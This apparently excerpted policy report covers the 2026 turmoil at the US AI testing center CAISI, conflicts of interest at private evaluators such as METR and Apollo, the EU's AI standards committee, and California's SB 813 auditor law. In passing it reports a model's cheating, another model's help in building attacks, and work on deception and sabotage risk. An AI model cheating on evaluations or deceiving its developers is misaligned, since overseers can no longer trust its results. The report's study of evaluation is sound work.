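The center's small budget is another weakness. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, gets, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer also counts half of a two-year federal loan, which brings the center's total to about $15 million, and puts the British institute's budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget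 of around $80 million to $90 million.

Transformer also points out that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for its models Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American center. Companies decide what to list, so the Americans may have found problems that never appeared. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a large donor to AI safety work, and the article argues for a stronger center.)

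No statute sets out the center's current duties, so an administration can easily reorganize it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee worked on in June 2026, would write those duties into law and raise the center's budget to $20 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making the center permanent.

### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

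In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the center. He was out of the job about four days later, and accounts differ on why.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the conservative Daily Signal, gives the department's version. In that account, Burns was still onboarding when the department chose someone else, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. Most press coverage describes a firing. According to MeriTalk, *The Washington Post* reported that the administration removed Burns after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, with which it was fighting over military use of the company's models.

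In its account, the department doesn't say why it changed its mind, so the *Post*'s explanation is the only one available. It would have been fair to ask whether Burns could judge a former employer's models impartially, but the usual solution is to keep the person out of decisions about that company. The center evidently did not bar everyone with such a background, since Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety in July.

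Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. On July 20 the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* quotes no reason from Fall, but a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement had called him the "next Director" and did not describe the appointment as temporary. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts him as the third chief to leave in about a year.

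NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still didn't have one in early November.

### The testing agreements and the June order

The center expanded its testing in Fall's first weeks. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before release (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

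Less than a week later, the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the old address first showed an error message and later a link to the center's general site. The department gave no explanation, and there is no sign that the agreements ended.

On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency are to develop a classified method for measuring models' hacking ability, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides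 which models cross it.

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But developers without security clearances may not learn how the government judged their own models, and the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. In most of the disputes over accreditors and raters, both sides could read the disputed criteria. Here the public can't see what the test measures or what counts as failing, so it can't tell whether the NSA treats two companies alike.

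Some officials complained to *The Wall Street Journal* that the order also gave other agencies work the center was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The following month, the White House started a cybersecurity initiative called Gold Eagle. NDTV reports that the named participants included the Commerce Department but not the center.

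### The halt in publication

A week after the June order, the *Journal* reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The center was expected to keep testing models for the government's own use, according to the report, which relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman did not deny the report, saying only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

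The halt cannot have been complete, because the center published two assessments of Chinese models in July. The first covered GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai. Anyone can download this model, so the center ran it on its own servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. The center combines many tests into one scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance.

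Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's ability fell roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On the center's own private software test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Buyers can't easily do this kind of check themselves. The center also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused tasks that required building working attacks on a browser's code.

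The second assessment, a joint project with the British institute, covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

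Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the halt or approved these two reports individually. Either approach would be worrying even if every report was accurate, because the public would mostly learn about the weaknesses of foreign models. Fact-checkers face the same objection when they choose which claims to check. But the July reports also included results for American models for comparison, and some were unflattering. With its outer safeguards switched off, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on the main test of building attacks, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

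ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research by November 8. The center released its guidance on uplift 16 days later, so it can evidently still publish on methods.

### Questions from both parties

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in a June 26 letter to let the center publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) praises the center's work on DeepSeek for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and argues that private testers benefit when they can see its findings. Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Lutnick, who formally supervises the center, only received a copy.

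Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. Khanna (2026) asks why Burns and Fall left, why the web page was deleted and why the reports were blocked. Citing press reports, he describes both directors as ousted, though the department says Fall resigned.

Khanna also complains that the center no longer publishes results on Chinese propaganda and censorship, which Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to study. The full report on GLM-5.2 supports this, since it covers general ability, hacking, security and safeguards but not political content. The report doesn't show whether the center skipped those tests or withheld the results. The plan called for publication only "as appropriate", so withholding the results would not clearly violate it.

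The pressure on the center comes from inside the administration, and Republicans in Congress are among its defenders. This looks different from the campaigns against ESG raters or NewsGuard, in which officials of one party attacked an organization's values. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the center. The company has its own reasons to prefer this to stricter oversight, because federal testing is voluntary.

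### The unpublished evaluation framework

The June order gave agencies until August 1 to work out how the voluntary reviews would operate. On August 4, officials went over a draft framework in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only companies that might take part would see the details.

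Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Some conservatives also objected. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, accepts that the White House meant well but says the secrecy favors the few large companies that know the standards over competitors that don't.

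It was unclear whether the White House kept the framework secret for security reasons. Security would be a better reason to withhold the test questions than the procedure. Smaller developers could know which models qualify for review, how long the review takes and who decides, without learning anything that would help a hacker.

### Closer to the White House

On October 12 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The report, summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), attributes the plan to a White House official and does not name the three. A senior Commerce official also told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, their role began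 in about April, when Burns lost the job, and they were already helping to manage the center when Budd wrote to them in June.

The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been "asked to informally report" to a White House office. The two stories may describe the same arrangement. Neither proves that the three officials moved. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

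The White House official justified the move by arguing that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. The official was right that there was a problem. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and in June the center had little say when the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested a model just before the restrictions took it offline, but the results had little effect on the decision.

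Supporters say that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Even an independent tester is not much use if nobody listens to it. But the reporting line is informal, so nobody is required to listen to the center, and Cairncross reportedly helped order the halt in publication. The center might gain influence over decisions while the public learns less about how it reached its conclusions.

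National security is the administration's best argument for secrecy. A detailed report on how a model evades its safeguards could help criminals, and officials worried that Mythos and similar models would help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But the center already had a way to handle this risk. In its GLM-5.2 report, it published scores and general descriptions while keeping several of the tests private. It even disclosed that the model would help build attacks, which is useful to criminals but also to companies deciding whether to use the model.

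### Whether anyone changed a finding

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might have the center's findings "altered or muted" to please the technology industry. If the *Journal*'s sources are right, officials have already muted some findings. No former official, member of Congress or news report has identified an altered finding.

The July reports are mildly reassuring. The center called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable downloadable model at its release and found it harder to hijack than other Chinese models it had tested, so the reports don't read as if someone had rewritten them to suit the administration. The joint report on Kimi K3 scores GLM-5.2 at 24% for building attacks, slightly above the 21% in the center's own report, but small differences in how the teams ran the test could explain the gap.

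Altering those results would also have been risky, because anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public tests, and British officials had their own copy of the Kimi K3 results. But few people outside the developer and the government can test unreleased American models, and those who do are often bound by confidentiality agreements. If an official softened a finding about one of those models, the public would probably learn of it only from a leak.

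## Private AI evaluators and standards committees accused of serving companies or funders

Private evaluators depend on AI companies for access, and on donors or clients for money. Conservative critics say the best-known evaluators belong to a network that serves Anthropic. Other critics, including some who worry a lot about AI, say evaluators are too dependent on AI companies to criticize them. Both accusations rely on many of the same facts.

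### Who pays the evaluators

The donors that METR names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. Its refusal to take AI companies' money extends to donations from frontier developers' employees, though this rule used to be looser. According to Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR was once open to such donations if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. (Elizabeth Barnes founded METR.)

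Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, charges for its work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that it generally asks for a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation. Apollo has also had philanthropic money, including $2,178,700 listed in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. (Open Philanthropy is the former name of Coefficient Giving.)

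In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and setting up a separate team to build products such as software that monitors AI agents. Selling products is riskier than charging for evaluations, because Apollo might later have to judge the monitoring of a developer that had bought its software. The conflict-of-interest rules Apollo published two months before the announcement don't mention product sales. Brundage and colleagues point out that Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron, which paid it $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing.

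FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models' safeguards, relies on philanthropy to protect its independence but also does some contract consulting, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. Epoch AI, which writes benchmarks and tracks the industry's growth, depends heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone.

Brundage's own organization, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), is a think tank that promotes audits but does not plan to sell them. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that it had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI products and writes standards for them, and Fathom, the group behind California's SB 813. Brundage,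 in *The Launch of AVERI*, adds that some donors are current or former employees of frontier companies, though not executives, and that no donor supplies most of the money. AVERI doesn't certify these companies, so the employees' donations matter less than they would at METR. But the insurer and Fathom both want audits to become common, and AVERI's research could help make that happen.

### Who lets the evaluators in

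Developers decide how much an evaluator sees and often have some say in what it publishes. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public version. FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that nondisclosure agreements often prevent it from commenting on tests of unreleased models, but that it won't sign anything limiting what it says about public ones.

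Anthropic used a better method in 2025, when METR reviewed the company's report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could tell readers whether the redactions were reasonable without revealing what they covered. METR still had to assume that Anthropic was answering its questions in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

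In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like" access for outside evaluators working inside the company, and named METR as an example. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case for such access. Evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release, but a company may have used it internally long before then, and some of the worst risks depend on how the company monitors its own systems. The argument is a good one, though Apollo has a commercial interest in it because it wants to be an embedded evaluator.

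Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on October 15 that METR's access had begun and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received equipment and office space from Anthropic, which can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

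OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less access than Altman had promised. Goodfire's role is also awkward because Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, took part in its $50 million fundraising round in 2025.

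### The accusation of a single network

Administration officials criticized Anthropic before anyone moved into its offices. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By September 2026 the main target was effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of whose members work on AI safety. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Pentagon post that demanded "Americanism, not effective altruism" and a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, who called the ideology "dangerous".

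Conservative writers have supplied the details. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the conservative Stanford Review, alleges a premeditated campaign through political action committees, philanthropies and research groups. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls METR Anthropic's "favored" evaluator and compares AI safety groups to the "censorship industry", the same comparison that officials made about NewsGuard. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

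1. Wealthy donors who own Anthropic stock fund evaluators, think tanks and journalism programs.
2. These groups publicize the dangers of AI.
3. The publicity creates demand for safety rules, and for evaluators to enforce them.
4. Anthropic can afford to follow the rules more easily than smaller competitors can, so its stock rises and the donors have more to give.

Bass (2026), a commentator on X, makes the most extreme version of the argument, concluding that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". Bass says that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock, most of its portfolio, and that METR therefore cannot afford to let Anthropic fail.

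### The administration's quarrel with Anthropic

The administration has a separate dispute with Anthropic, which makes its criticism harder to take at face value. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military with the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. He also said no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The company sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked some of the measures in March.

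A ban on doing business with Anthropic could in principle cover its auditors. Large consulting firms such as Accenture have military contracts, and few would risk them to inspect one AI company. Accenture still agreed in September to evaluate Anthropic, so the threat had evidently faded by then. Individuals have more reason to worry, since Collin Burns reportedly lost the top post at CAISI because he had worked at Anthropic.

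The administration's own policy also depends on evaluators. On September 29, about two weeks after the Pentagon's post, leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Most people who have tested frontier models have worked at an AI company, a safety nonprofit or a government institute. If officials disqualify people from the first two, the companies will have trouble finding competent evaluators.

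### What the documented ties show

Many of the ties are real. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz and his wife mainly funded, gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Georgetown policy center CSET. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, then joined the Biden White House and hired a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, who helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep those limits.

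Buchanan answered that he had followed every ethics rule and reported only to President Biden and senior staff. The Washington Examiner also notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Export controls are weak evidence of a scheme, because many Republicans also wanted to keep the chips from China. In 2025 Moskovitz moved the Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can't profit from it personally, but the charity can still give away more if Anthropic's stock rises.

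METR's link to this money is indirect. It doesn't list Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its donors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traces $10 million to METR from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute Matheny now runs, and says Coefficient Giving had funded the program. Gyges suspects that everyone knew where the money would end up, but admits having no proof.

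Another tie between METR and Anthropic, through Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has attracted less attention. Tallinn led the same 2021 fundraising round for Anthropic, and METR has received funding on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly his money.

The personal ties are closer. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Ajeya Cotra moved from Open Philanthropy to METR. Joe Carlsmith went directly from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic to help design the character of its models (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

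Anthropic tries to influence the law. In early 2026, it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. A larger opposing fund, Leading the Future, is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president. Anthropic also shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Nathan Calvin, of the AI safety group Encode, attacked the bill and much of the company's other conduct. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but listed other decisions that had cost it money, such as supporting California's safety law, SB 53, and refusing to sell to Chinese companies.

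Calvin's attack is hard to explain if the safety groups all work for Anthropic. The same is true of *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, which criticizes Public First Action for hiding the donors behind at least $5.5 million. It was published by Transformer, which is funded largely by Coefficient Giving. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies to oppose them. These people share friends and donors, but they publicly disagree about what Anthropic should be allowed to do.

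Another problem with Bass's theory is that almost any evidence would fit it. Under the theory, a reassuring METR report would show that METR was protecting Anthropic's stock, and an alarming one would show that METR was spreading the fear that helps Anthropic get the rules it wants.

### Too close to criticize

The opposite accusation, that evaluators are too close to AI companies, is better supported because evaluators admit much of it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and Gyges estimates that the free tokens METR uses are worth millions of dollars.

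Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges rightly objects that a bank cannot expel its supervisors, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at METR or Apollo, agree that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access.

This argument rests more on METR's incentives than on evidence that it has softened any report. METR publicized GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and in October 2026 it questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz. But both reviews reached conclusions that the developers liked. A more informative test would be whether METR kept its access after saying that a model was too dangerous to use.

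Accenture has a more serious conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to embed evaluators, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. A month later, Anthropic wrote in an update that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture, whose programmers work with Claude every day, does not obviously meet that standard.

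### The European standards committee

Companies can also influence audits by helping to write the criteria. In the European Union, much of that work belongs to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC set up to write standards for the AI Act. Regulators presume that a company following an officially listed standard has met the matching legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"), so the committee has a lot of influence over what the law requires in practice.

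In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. It found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four people each. The consultants are a particular concern because outsiders can't always tell which clients they serve.

In their defense, companies argue that the people who build AI systems know what an auditor can test, and that a standard has to be possible to follow if it is to protect anyone. National standards bodies, not companies, vote on standards after a public comment period, and the European Commission reviews a standard before giving it legal effect. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part, and some receive EU money to do so.

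These safeguards are useful, but most of the influence comes earlier, when members draft the text. Drafting takes years of meetings. Microsoft can pay an employee to attend them, which most charities can't afford to do. A headcount may exaggerate the problem, since a small German company and Microsoft often want different things. But the standards involve political questions, such as how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. FASB's board members must cut ties with their former employers, while members of JTC 21 can keep their jobs at companies that the standards will affect.

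The standards are also late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the first major draft, on quality management, didn't go out for public comment until that October. The same month, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work by letting small groups finish delayed drafts and by skipping a final vote in some cases. These changes may be necessary, but they give organizations with few staff even less chance to object. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, partly because the standards weren't ready. Critics who suspect companies of stalling can't easily prove it, because writing standards for a new technology is slow anyway.

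### AVERI's rules for auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose rules that address many of these complaints. On independence, their main proposals are:

- A lead auditor may not directly own stock in the company under audit, and everyone else involved must disclose any they own.
- An auditing firm should not depend on one client for a large share of its revenue. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but the limit for AI may have to be higher because there are so few frontier developers.
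- Firms must keep audits strictly separate from consulting.
- People who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, should wait through a cooling-off period. If this would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical job under someone else's direction.
- Contracts should follow standard terms, so that a company can't shop for an auditor that asks for less.

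They also want auditors' pay not to depend on the audit's result, but consider this insufficient because an auditor may still hope the client will hire it again. They recommend research into other ways of paying auditors.

Auditors would also get much more access than they usually have, including versions of models without safeguards, incident reports, meeting notes and interviews with staff. They would run tests in secure environments so that the developer couldn't watch the tests and train its models to pass them. An independent mediator would settle disputes over access. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst and report accordingly. This would give companies a reason to cooperate even without a law requiring it, but only if customers or regulators read the report.

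Employees of METR, Apollo, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain from more auditing, helped write the paper. That is a reason for caution about its case for more audits, but its independence rules would mostly make work harder for these same organizations.

### Which ties should count

One way to judge an evaluator's ties to an AI company is to imagine the same ties with a company one dislikes. Suppose xAI chose an evaluator whose managers were friends of xAI's executives, gave the evaluator free tokens, and could end its access at any time. Safety advocates would not accept that evaluator's promise of professionalism, and conservatives are entitled to the same doubts about METR and Anthropic.

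By this test, a developer's power to withdraw access is the most serious problem, and it affects every evaluator. Commercial relationships come next. Accenture would stay within the usual revenue limit, because even $1 billion over five years would be well under 1% of its sales, but it might break a rule that separates audits from other business. Close personal ties between managers matter too, and METR could reduce the problem by keeping people with such ties off its Anthropic team.

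Donors' stock matters less, since a grant that passes through several organizations gives nobody much control over a report. The AVERI proposals still give it too little attention, because they cover auditors' own investments but not their donors'. METR could publish the market value of its free tokens and the original source of every large grant.

Other complaints should count for little. The Foundation for Freedom Online objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, but that has no bearing on measurements of how long software tasks take. The foundation also treats RAND's federal funding as suspicious, although METR's critics now control the federal government. An evaluator's politics would matter more if the evaluator set the threshold for what counts as too dangerous. Effective altruists are mostly on the left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, and a panel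 of only effective altruists should not set that threshold for everyone.

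## Laws and agreements that give private AI auditors a role

Outside evaluators of the leading AI companies have mostly worked at the companies' invitation. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws about auditing AI developers, members of Congress drafted a federal licensing system, and six companies promised the White House they would hire external auditors. These schemes address some complaints about conflicts of interest, but most also give elected officials or their appointees a say in who does the audits.

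### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019 and developed the idea in a 2023 paper. It works roughly as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a limit on how often a product injures people.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which devise their own methods for achieving that outcome.
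3. It requires companies to hire one of these regulators but lets them choose which.
4. It checks the regulators' results and revokes the license of any that does badly.

Suppose a state limits self-driving taxis to one serious injury per ten million miles. One licensed regulator might inspect each company's software, while another might put sensors in the cars and study near misses. Taxi companies would prefer whichever method was cheaper and less intrusive, so the regulators would have a reason to keep improving. A government agency has less reason to improve and often struggles to hire people who understand the newest systems.

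The risk is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, as happened with credit ratings. The state could catch a lenient taxi regulator fairly quickly by counting injuries, but it would have much more trouble catching one that was lenient about biological weapons, because years might pass without an attack whether or not the regulator did its job.

In a regulatory market, the government makes the political decision of how much harm to allow, and specialists choose the methods for staying within that limit. This division is sensible in principle, but the party in power would control both the limit and the specialists' licenses.

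### SB 813's first version

State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, proposed a version of this idea in California's SB 813. The bill text that the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in April 2025 would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. Each applicant would write its own plan for certifying AI models and applications. The attorney general could accept or reject a plan but not modify it.

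The bill made certification voluntary but gave companies a strong incentive to seek it. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a complete defense in court unless the defendant had acted intentionally. The committee's analysts gave the example of a company that installs certified self-driving software in its cars, notices serious safety problems and deploys the cars anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable.

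Immunity would have given companies a strong reason to get certified and to look for the certificate that was easiest to get. The analysts warned of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers competing for clients. The attorney general was supposed to prevent this, but several groups doubted that the office had the staff or technical knowledge to do so. The certifiers' annual independence audits would not have helped much either, because each certifier would have audited itself.

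Fathom, which sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of organizations could qualify as certifiers and said it was one of them. Three advocacy groups questioned whether any other organization could qualify. Fathom may have thought this was the best way to make AI safer, but it was asking the state to create a valuable license that Fathom itself hoped to hold.

Consumer Attorneys of California and the California Chamber of Commerce, which seldom agree, both opposed the bill. The attorneys' group, whose members represent injured people, argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards. The Chamber objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. Both groups were protecting their members' interests, but the lawyers' argument was stronger because a company that had taken proper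 care would usually have a good defense without the bill.

McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. The pedestrian's family could rebut this with evidence, and the presumption would not protect the company that ran the cars. He also agreed to have the attorney general write conflict-of-interest rules requiring certifiers to report on their directors and donors.

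### The seven-member commission

A later version of SB 813 dropped the presumption and replaced the attorney general with a new state commission, according to the legislature's digests. The commission was to write two sets of standards by June 2026. One would cover the minimum needed to comply with state law, and the other would identify AI systems that substantially exceeded that minimum. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would apply the higher standard.

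According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the governor would have appointed five of the seven commissioners. The other two were the attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board, or people they chose. Encode, the AI safety group, asked that the legislature appoint some commissioners so that no branch of government had too much influence. McNerney agreed to give one appointment to the speaker of the Assembly and one to the Senate Rules Committee.

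This changed less than it seemed to. The governor would still have chosen four of the seven members, because the same amendments replaced the president of the accountancy board with an accountant appointed by the governor. The accountant would represent the accounting and auditing profession, which could expect a lot of business from AI audits.

The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, cybersecurity, transportation and everything else that uses AI. Established standards organizations bring together thousands of experts over many years. The Chamber also asked whether the commission would have to follow the usual state procedures, such as public notice and comment, before adopting a standard.

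These were good questions, although the Chamber's members would also benefit from a slower process. FASB also has seven members, but it covers only accounting and has its own technical staff. The Assembly committee's analysts similarly suggested giving the commission more staff or specialized working groups to draft the standards, and tying their adoption to the state's ordinary rulemaking procedures.

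TechNet, a technology trade association, pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut, and argued that companies might face several incompatible state definitions of best practice. Supporters such as the Alliance for Secure AI replied that a standing commission could keep its standards current, while technical rules in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect.

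### What California enacted

Legislators settled the dispute over the commission by dropping it from the bill. The Senate approved the final version of SB 813 by 37 to 0 on August 30, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop the application requirements and criteria for IVOs by January 1, 2028. The agency must identify and consider existing safety standards for AI systems, but it does not have to write its own.

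The main rules are these:

- **Payment.** An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result.
- **Independence.** The agency must consider whether an IVO is free of the company's control and has no operational or management dependence on it.
- **Suspension.** The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The grounds it must consider include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that "reasonably calls into question" the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.
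- **Annual reports.** Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security information, but must explain the redactions where it can.

The annual reports describe the IVOs themselves, so legislators might learn how an IVO tests models but not what it found. They could still notice if one developer began to provide most of its money.

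No company has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The pedestrian's family could now sue, and a jury might hear that the software had passed an audit. An unfavorable audit could presumably help the family for the same reason.

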